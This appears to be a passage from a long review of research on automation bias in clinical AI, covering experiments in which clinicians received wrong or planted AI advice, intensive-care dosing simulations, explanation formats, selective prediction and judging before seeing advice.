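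The explanations were meant to help clinicians catch a model that was relying on the wrong thing, but they failed to do so. They may have made the sound model slightly more helpful, though the extra 1.5 points is too small to support a firm conclusion. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result without planted errors. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI and were right 82.5% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with an added map of the image regions behind the prediction, but the further gain from the map was not statistically significant.

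*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that wrong advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice. In a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below the baseline. According to the review, correct recommendations raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, but that must be a ratio of odds, since anyone who is right more than 10% of the time cannot become ten times as likely to be right.

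The pathology experiment has the closest baseline because the same experts judged the same images with and without the AI. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI also reduced the effect of time pressure. The researchers could not have seen this benefit, or the correct answers that some pathologists gave up, from the assisted round alone.

### Advice labelled as human

A clinician who accepts a false suggestion from software might also accept it from a colleague. Gaube and colleagues tested this by giving participants the same human-written advice but telling some of them that it came from an AI. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), inaccurate advice made clinicians significantly less accurate whichever source they believed it had.

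This weakens the claim that doctors give advice extra weight because it comes from a machine. At least some of what researchers measure as automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice, which would also explain why Vinas and colleagues got the same pattern from volunteers who were never told about an AI. The label experiment cannot settle the matter, because it could have missed a real difference. A name on a screen is also a poor substitute for a colleague whose judgement a doctor has known for years. Roy and colleagues cite other research in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate.

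The difference between the two explanations matters to a hospital because a prognostic tool with a systematic error shows it to everyone in the unit on every shift, while a colleague with a mistaken habit misleads only the doctors who ask.

### Language models with planted errors

Chatbots raise the same problem in a different form, because they supply a fluent argument along with a diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of physicians using ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them.

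The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians and left the other half's recommendations unchanged. The trial's registration, copied in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored it for its list of possible diagnoses, its use of the evidence and the next steps it proposed.

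The physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

These averages probably understate the harm from a single flawed recommendation, because the flawed group also received three unaltered ones. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the whole adjusted difference comes from the three flawed recommendations, where it would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a planted error may be even larger.

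Like the mammography experiment, the trial had no unaided group. All the physicians had ChatGPT, so the 14 points are a difference between better and worse advice. When half the recommendations were flawed, physicians may have done worse than they would have alone, or better. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians reliable at spotting errors. It doesn't show that the training was useless, since there was no untrained group.

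*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested a warning system with 72 AI-trained physicians. They judged six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time three of the six recommendations contained planted errors for every participant. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from the judgements of three other language models. This group scored significantly higher. The ratings helped physicians identify which cases needed closer scrutiny, which general training could not do. However, the ratings are also automated advice, and doctors may come to rely on a green light just as uncritically.

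### When the errors are the tool's own

Planted errors can fall on cases that clinicians would have found easy, whereas a real system tends to fail on difficult ones, where the clinician may have gone wrong anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often that happens in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 randomly selected consultations, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and the doctors did not see its suggestions.

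The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations and 47 of the unaided ones, a little under 40% overall. The researchers did not plant these errors. The doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 cases (57%) when it was visible, compared with 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden.

So most of the apparent deference may not have been deference. The 57% alone would overstate the assistant's effect, because it includes many mistakes that doctors make without it. The adjusted difference between the groups was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 37, which is compatible with anything from no over-reliance to serious over-reliance.

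The doctors also matched correct suggestions more often when they could see them, in 52% of all consultations compared with 39%. Matches with wrong suggestions rose less, from 16% to 21% of all consultations. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations with at least one correct diagnosis rose from 62% to 75% after adjustment. The share with a correct first diagnosis rose from 48% to 57%, which could be due to chance.

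This result is encouraging, but the comparison makes the assistant look somewhat better than it is. The unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up, which a doctor with a puzzling patient would do in practice. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations, although the researchers have published their data and code for others to check.

### How well the experiments represent practice

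The overall accuracy in these experiments cannot be applied to a ward, because the advice was deliberately wrong in a third or a half of cases, and few hospitals would knowingly buy software with that error rate. An inexperienced radiologist who got 62% right with a tool that was wrong 30% of the time would do better with one that was wrong 5% of the time.

Goddard's review found that people check less when errors are rare, so clinicians may well be more likely to accept any given false suggestion in practice than in an experiment. Participants in an experiment may also suspect that some of the advice is deliberately wrong, and the physicians in the ChatGPT trials had just been taught to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. Experiments with frequent errors might therefore overstate the total harm while understating how readily clinicians would accept an occasional false prediction.

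A simulated tool introduces a different distortion, because its errors may do more or less harm than real ones. Doctors will reject an absurd invented suggestion more easily than a typical machine error. But a suggestion that a researcher has designed to be plausible, on a case that most doctors would have solved, can do more harm than a real model's mistake, which doctors sometimes make on their own. In 19 of the 47 unaided consultations in which the assistant was wrong, the family doctor made the same mistake.

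Wrong advice is harder to define for prognosis. A 3% risk of readmission is not wrong just because the patient is readmitted, since about 3 in 100 such patients should be. To give clinicians a false prognosis, an experimenter has to change the probability itself, as Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did with the risk of cancer, and then needs an independent estimate of what the probability should have been.

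No patient suffered if a participant in these experiments chose the wrong answer. A doctor who will have to face the family might check more carefully, and can usually go back to the bedside, which a written vignette does not allow. But a participant at home with a headset isn't distracted by monitor alarms or a second patient waiting. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more. Simulations with a mannequin and a bedside nurse, such as the one described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put intensive-care doctors in slightly more realistic conditions.

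The little evidence from real care does not suggest that responsibility for patients removes automation bias. *Black Box Warning* reports that 10% of cases in the study of false atrial fibrillation readings mentioned earlier led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Roy and colleagues also cite research by Fenton and colleagues on older mammography software in routine screening, where the AUROC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it.

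Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object more broadly that evaluations often fail to capture when decision support is useful, because they concentrate on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. An intensivist might use a discharge prediction to decide which patient to examine first, then make her own judgement at the bedside. An experiment that scored only her final risk estimate would show no benefit from the tool. This is a good reason to measure more than reliance, but a patient discharged because of a false prediction is still at risk.

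### Average accuracy often rises

In trials with real patients, AI assistance has improved several kinds of detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading work. They did not miss more tumours, since cancers that came to light between screening rounds were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without).

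The review describes two trials of software that marks suspicious tissue during a colonoscopy. In both, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The share rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in the trial with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the trial with 1,058. Neither trial measured whether fewer people died.

These results are compatible with automation bias, because overall outcomes improve as long as correct advice helps more patients than wrong advice harms. Radiologists in the MASAI trial may have missed some cancers because the software did not flag them, while finding a larger number because it did. The trial's totals don't show how many cancers were missed or found for these reasons.

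Results are less favourable outside detection tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* includes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through diagnostic vignettes with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians must have disregarded a lot of good advice, because copying the model's answers would have given them far higher scores. Over-reliance therefore cannot explain the result.

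Average performance can also improve while the clinicians who needed the least help do worse. Roy and colleagues cite research by Povyakalo and colleagues on older mammography software, which raised sensitivity by 0.016 among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from harmless findings but lowered it by 0.145 among the six best readers.

Cusacovich and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the virtual clinic. The assistant raised the chance of including the right diagnosis by 44 percentage points on the most difficult quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest quarter. Some of this is an artefact of how the researchers defined a difficult case, which was one that the unaided doctors in the same experiment had got wrong. With only about three unaided consultations per case, some cases would land in the most difficult group through bad luck alone, and these would look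 better on almost any second attempt, even without an assistant. The researchers therefore treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test.

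## How intensive-care doctors respond to unsafe advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors at the bedside of a simulated patient and gave them treatment advice, some of it dangerous. Most clinicians in the other experiments read scans, tissue samples or case reports. The simulated patients had sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors support the failing circulation with intravenous fluid and vasopressors. Badly wrong doses of either can be fatal, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient.

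### The simulated ward round

Each doctor saw six patients in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The causes of sepsis included pneumonia, COVID-19 and an infected heart valve. The room held a mannequin that the doctor could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A member of the research team played the bedside nurse. After assessing the patient, the doctor chose fluid and noradrenaline rates for the next hour and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if already senior.

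A large screen then showed the doses that an AI system supposedly recommended, along with four kinds of explanation. The doctor set both doses again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically. This question separates advice the doctor merely disagrees with from advice the doctor considers dangerous.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues wrote all the recommendations themselves for the study in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024). Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The advice for the first patient was always safe, to give the doctors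 some reason to trust the system. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

### What the doctors stopped and what they let through

| | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose | 80 ml per hour | 40 ml per hour |
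| Average change in noradrenaline dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average number of times the eyes rested on the AI screen (19 doctors) | 700 | 960 |

The doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and let 13 through. Each doctor saw only two, so at least 7 of the 38 let one or both through. The paper's abstract reports a higher rejection rate of 92% by including about 7 recommendations that doctors did not stop but wanted to discuss with someone else. Festor et al. assume that a colleague would most likely have rejected the dose. This is reasonable, but no colleague was consulted in the study, and at night in a real unit the senior doctor may be at home, with only a description over the phone.

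Junior doctors, those with less than five years of intensive-care experience, stopped 79% of the unsafe dose recommendations, and senior doctors stopped 83%. These figures don't quite average to the overall 83%, but the mismatch is about one recommendation. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Junior doctors asked for another opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Counting those requests, junior doctors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations, and senior doctors 91%. A junior doctor with someone to ask may therefore be about as safe as a senior doctor working alone, at least when the advice is this extreme.

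The doctors also stopped about 44 of the 152 safe recommendations. Some of this may be under-reliance and some legitimate disagreement, because the doctors' own first doses varied widely for the same patient. Stopping safe recommendations would matter more in practice, where unsafe advice should be much rarer. If 10 in 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and the doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Doctors who interrupted the system that often and almost never found a dangerous error would probably abandon it or check it less carefully.

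Looking only at whether doctors stopped a dose also misses smaller effects on their own prescriptions. They changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 cases (46%). After unsafe advice, they changed the noradrenaline dose by 0.08 on average. This was twice the typical difference between a doctor's starting dose and the group's average in the eye-tracking sample (0.04). The average change could reflect small changes by many doctors or large changes by a few. For at least one patient, the shift was no longer apparent when the researchers left out doctors who had asked for help, so the doctors most influenced may have been those who knew they were unsure.

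Festor and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. This contrasts with the stopping rates, but it does not establish that unsafe advice influenced the doctors as strongly as safe advice did. The measure is unstable when the advice is close to the doctor's first dose, as safe noradrenaline doses often were, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

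### Where they looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for only 19 of them, half the sample. These 19 were less experienced than the whole group. They looked at the AI screen 37% more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, so they evidently noticed something odd, but they did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. Festor and colleagues concluded that the doctors made no visible attempt to find out why the recommendation might be unsafe.

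A less worrying explanation is that the doctors did not need to look again, because they had examined the patient and chosen a dose a few minutes earlier. A doctor who remembers that the blood pressure is high can reject a large increase in noradrenaline without rechecking. Relying on memory would fail with a less obvious error, such as advice that overlooks one abnormal blood result. Mosier and Skitka define automation bias by how people search for information, so under their definition failing to recheck is a warning sign even when the decision is right.

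Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Doctors looked slightly more often at the explanations beside it after unsafe advice, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a modest difference.

### A nurse who argued for the unsafe dose

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the recommended dose. The arguments covered the technology's benefits and limitations and the legal position. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had planned to stop the dose but agreed to let it run.

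The reported persuasion rate of 5% is out of all 38 doctors, including any who had already accepted the dose. If doctors stopped the dose in 83% of these cases, their usual rate, the nurse had only about 32 doctors to persuade and persuaded 2, or about 6%. That is still low, but the numbers are too small to conclude much about junior doctors in particular.

A stranger following a script probably influences a doctor less than a nurse who has looked after the patient all night would. But a real nurse would often be the one who objects to the dose. The experiment measured only how far a colleague could lead a doctor into an error, and on most units colleagues also prevent many errors.

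### Why these results look better than the mammography results

The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment graded only about 20% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, whereas the intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses. The two figures measure different things, because the radiologists had to find the right category, while the doctors only had to recognise that a dose was dangerous, which is much easier than choosing the best dose.

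Nagendran and colleagues describe the unsafe recommendations as deliberately extreme, meant to give a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. This made the unsafe doses easy to recognise. Doctors might have been less likely to stop borderline doses, which many clinicians would dislike but which did not meet the definition of unsafe. The 17% of unsafe doses that the doctors did not stop is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate for ordinary errors.

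The doctors also committed to a dose before seeing the screen, so they could compare the advice with their own view. The simulation cannot show how much this helped, because every doctor committed to a dose first.

The briefing gave the doctors another reason for caution, because the researchers told them that the system had performed well on old records but that nobody had tested it prospectively, on new patients as they came in. Doctors get a rather different message from a hospital that has bought a certified product and trained its staff to use it. The question about stopping the recommendation probably also made the doctors more cautious, since it raised the possibility of danger with every patient.

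The doctors also worked without a deadline or another patient waiting, and took 5.4 minutes per case on average in the eye-tracking sample. In other respects the simulation may have been harder than normal work. Intensive-care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and leave the nurse to adjust the dose, so choosing exact hourly rates was unfamiliar. Festor and colleagues defend this design by pointing out that AI systems for sepsis treatment tend to recommend doses directly.

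### Advice without a planted error

An earlier experiment by the same group measured how much AI recommendations can change doctors' prescriptions when the recommendations are not deliberately extreme. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors computerised vignettes based on 24 real Boston patients with sepsis. The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a model trained on the records of 17,083 patients to identify which doses tended to precede better outcomes.

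Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients, the first four as practice. For some patients they saw only the clinical data. For others they also saw what doctors had given similar patients in the past, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with the five patient characteristics that mattered most. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare doses prescribed with and without advice.

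| Information added to the patient's data | Difference in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' past doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences were statistically significant for the AI's advice, both with and without an explanation, but not for other doctors' doses. This doesn't show that doctors defer more to a machine than to colleagues. The gap between 70 and 90 ml is small compared with how much the effect varied, and the two kinds of advice recommended different amounts. The screen also showed the AI's advice as one number but the colleagues' doses as a spread, in which a doctor can find support for many prescriptions.

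Doctors' doses became more alike when the advised dose was lower than what unadvised doctors prescribed, but more varied when it was higher. Perhaps some doctors followed a recommendation to give more while others refused. A hospital that buys a decision-support system to make treatment more uniform could therefore make it less uniform for some patients.

Neither experience nor attitude to AI clearly predicted how closely a doctor followed the recommendations, whereas experience gave the radiologists and pathologists some protection. An expert in reading mammograms can recognise a wrong category, but even an intensive-care consultant has no agreed right dose to compare with the AI's.

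The doctors were not enthusiastic about the system. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated their likelihood of using one like it at 2.55 and consultants at 2.16. As a group they still prescribed differently after seeing its advice, so scepticism reported in a staff survey would be poor evidence that a tool has little influence. The experiment had no correct doses to compare against and no patient outcomes, so it is unknown whether an AI recommendation that moved a doctor by 90 ml an hour would be correcting a mistake or causing one.

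### A wrong dose and a wrong prognosis

A wrong survival probability would probably be harder to catch than the unsafe doses in the simulation. Doctors know the usual dose range for noradrenaline, what the patient is receiving now and what a large increase would do to the blood pressure. But a 25% chance of survival is correct for some patients in almost any unit, and nothing on a particular patient's chart rules it out.

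A doctor might think that a woman with septic shock who has spent two days on a ventilator has a roughly even chance of surviving. A sound model would estimate 55%, but because of a data error the tool shows 25%. The doctor would probably suspect a fault if it showed 1%, but at 25% may just conclude that their own estimate was too optimistic.

An error stands out only if it is larger than the ordinary disagreement between doctors. In the eye-tracking sample, the first fluid doses differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml per hour, and the researchers had to make the unsafe recommendations extreme partly because reasonable practice covers such a wide range. If intensivists' survival estimates for one patient run from 30% to 70%, a tool can be wrong by 20 percentage points and still match one doctor's estimate. Asking a senior colleague helps less in this case, because the colleague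 cannot check the tool's estimate either and may already have seen it.

Dosing errors also tend to be easy to notice. A wrong noradrenaline dose changes the patient's blood pressure while the nurse is watching the monitor, so the nurse can correct it. A wrong prognosis sets off no alarm, and if it leads the team to withdraw life support, it can cause the death it predicted.

The direct evidence on wrong predictions is limited but mostly consistent. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment in which participants monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each patient was to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, even though the accompanying data did not support the prediction. The share of correct decisions cannot fall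 by more than 100%, so this figure must measure something else and is hard to convert into a number of patients. However, the participants clearly did not use the data in front of them to correct the AI.

The breast-imaging experiment is somewhat encouraging, because advanced residents did almost as well with false cancer risks as with plausible ones. But the false risks were far from the plausible ones, and the accompanying report described the abnormality. Unlike a cancer, which is already present when the radiologist looks at the scan, a patient's survival depends partly on future infections and on treatment the team has not yet chosen.

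Doctors can also do much worse on written intensive-care cases than in the Imperial simulation. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 medRxiv preprint, not peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians judged cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injury or disease. They made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the AI's advice was steered towards one, compared with 2.0% when the advice was aligned. Like the mammography results, this comparison lacks a group without advice. If the finding holds up, and if most of the participants had intensive-care training, it still suggests that such training is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice.

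## Explanations, withheld predictions and deciding before seeing the advice

Researchers have tried to protect doctors from wrong predictions by changing what the tool displays and when. The tool can give reasons for a prediction, or hide the predictions most likely to be wrong. A hospital can also ask doctors to record their own judgement before they open the tool.

### What an explanation shows

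The form of an explanation depends on the model. For a scan, the software usually draws a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the prediction. For a model that works from patient records, the software lists the measurements that raised or lowered the risk, such as a high lactate or a low platelet count. A language model writes a rationale in ordinary sentences. These explanations are meant to help doctors notice when a model relies on something irrelevant, so that they reject its prediction.

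Often an explanation points only to relevant evidence. A heat map over the base of the right lung shows which area influenced the model's prediction, but not whether the shadow there is pneumonia or fluid. Similarly, if a feature list shows that a woman with septic shock is 78 and has a high lactate, both facts are true whether her chance of survival is 25% or 55%, so the doctor can't tell from the list whether the model weighted them correctly. This may be why heat maps did not reduce the harm from biased predictions in the 2023 experiment on respiratory failure.

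A feature list also leaves out whatever the hospital does not record. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed seven doctors and nurses from an ICU in Bristol. One doctor gave the example of a delirious patient, who may need constant attention that the data do not capture. The clinicians wanted explanations in layers, so that they could read a little when busy and look up the rest. They also thought that a recommendation could bias their judgement or help them notice something they had missed.

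A written rationale has a further weakness because a language model produces it to fit the answer. If the answer is wrong, the rationale is usually a fluent argument for it. The rationale may not even describe how the model reached its answer.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice in different formats, with its errors left in.

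| Advice from GPT-4 | Accuracy of the advice | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
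| One diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Listing five diagnoses was the least helpful format, although doctors are trained to think in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so the reader stops considering other diagnoses.

They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's errors. It did help more than the list, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the rationale as with the bare diagnosis. The rationale's 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis must therefore have mostly other causes. GPT-4 was right about one more patient in 20 when it wrote out its reasoning, which would raise the accuracy of a radiologist who copies it by up to 5 points. Radiologists also followed correct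 advice somewhat more often when it came with a rationale.

When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the rationale no longer had a significant benefit. The results still favoured it after a statistical adjustment that used all the cases. The rationale may well help, but the evidence that it works by exposing errors is weak.

### Hiding the predictions most likely to be wrong

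Under selective prediction, the software withholds a prediction that is likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the clinician. The simplest rule uses the model's probability estimate. If a well-calibrated model estimates a probability *p* that a patient has pneumonia, and labels the patient positive when *p* is above 0.5, the chance that the label is wrong is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. That chance is 5% when *p* is 0.95 and 45% when *p* is 0.55. A developer who tolerates up to a 20% chance of error would show the label only when *p* is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8.

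The rule hides good advice along with bad. Among patients with a probability of 0.7, it withholds seven correct labels for every three wrong ones. It also doesn't stop wrong predictions that have a high probability, since a badly calibrated 0.95 still appears on the screen.

Developers have mostly tested rules for withholding predictions in simulations, which assume that a doctor who receives no prediction decides as if the tool did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read vignettes based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were present and chose treatments.

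Each clinician first handled three patients without AI, then six with it. Three of those six had at least one prediction that the researchers classed as potentially harmful. One group saw every prediction. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones, and had to confirm that the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition.

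The results below cover only the decisions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians missed 31 on their own and 42 when the software withheld its prediction, the same number as when it showed them a wrong one. The increase from 31 to 42 was statistically significant. The remaining 7-point loss in overall accuracy was not, so withholding may have restored accuracy more fully than the averages suggest. But missed treatment is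 probably the worse error in respiratory failure, because patients with untreated pneumonia can deteriorate quickly.

The likely reason is that clinicians took a blank as a sign that the condition was absent. Suppose the screen shows that heart failure is likely and withholds its prediction for pneumonia. The doctor now has an explanation for the breathlessness, and heart failure comes to mind more easily than pneumonia, which has no score beside it. Most hospital alarms and reports also appear only when something is wrong, so staff are used to taking their absence as reassurance. The clinicians did rate the cases as slightly harder when predictions were missing, which suggests that they noticed the gap but did not treat more patients in response.

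The experiment tested selective prediction under better conditions than a hospital could provide. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so they hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real system would show some wrong predictions and hide many more correct ones. Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of physicians, who made up most of the sample, by 10 points, and withholding those predictions recovered only 2. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points and recovered 13, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

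A withheld prediction may be less reassuring if the tool has a separate label for normal results. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software tagged some scans as normal and gave no confident prediction on others. Radiologists spent more time on the second group, but those scans were probably harder to read anyway, so the label may not explain the difference.

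### Recording a judgement first

Without altering the model, a hospital can have the intensivist enter her own estimate before the software shows its prediction, then keep or revise her answer. She can then compare the prediction with an opinion she formed independently. The stored first answers also give the hospital a continuing record of unaided accuracy. That record is imperfect, because a doctor who knows that a prediction is coming may think less hard about the first answer, and one who has used the tool for a year may have learned to make similar predictions.

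*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own. On findings that experts rarely disagree about, those who decided first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, at 94% compared with 96%. Overall accuracy was similar, at 90% for those who decided first and 91% for the others. With so few radiologists, any of these differences could be chance.

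The radiologists who decided first hardly used the AI, even though it was more accurate than they were. They revised 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's results. Writing down an answer first seems to have anchored them to it instead of to the AI's result. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An intensivist who has committed to a risk of 10% might likewise dismiss a correct prediction of 40%.

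An experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a more favourable trade-off. Judging first helped mainly when the AI's recommendation was wrong. When it was correct, participants were more accurate than an unaided group whether they judged before or after seeing it. Planning a lesson is very different from predicting survival, but the result suggests that judging first can protect people from wrong advice while keeping most of the benefit of correct advice.

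*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors benefited from AI advice whether they saw it before or after giving their own answers. The 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and commented on the differences. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85%. The 3-point gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

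This doesn't show that deciding first is the wrong order. The AI alone scored 87%, and the researchers planted no errors, so there was little bad advice to guard against. The 75% also comes from the same physicians' first answers, so some of their improvement may be due to looking at the case a second time. Still, in the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the physicians saw the AI's analysis, though they rose in 52.

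These physicians revised their answers far more readily than the veterinary radiologists did, perhaps because the AI commented on their reasoning instead of just flagging a finding. But the AI also appeared to anchor on the physicians' answers, despite an instruction to ignore them. When physicians answered first and pasted their answers into the system, the AI's own list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of the cases examined. When the AI went first, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in only 3% of cases. A hospital that wants a second opinion should therefore keep the doctor's estimate out of the model's input.

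Deciding first adds little time to each case. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. Everett and colleagues found that deciding first added 57 seconds to cases lasting more than ten minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was 92 seconds when they excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Entering a percentage on a ward round would be quicker, but one minute per patient would add 12 minutes to a round of 12 patients.

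### How mock jurors judged a second reading

A doctor who wrongly disagrees with software may have to defend that decision in court. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested whether the order of work affects how people judge such a doctor. In the experiment, 282 members of the public read about a radiologist who found no bleeding on a brain scan that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

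The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports how participants judged a radiologist who read a scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice.

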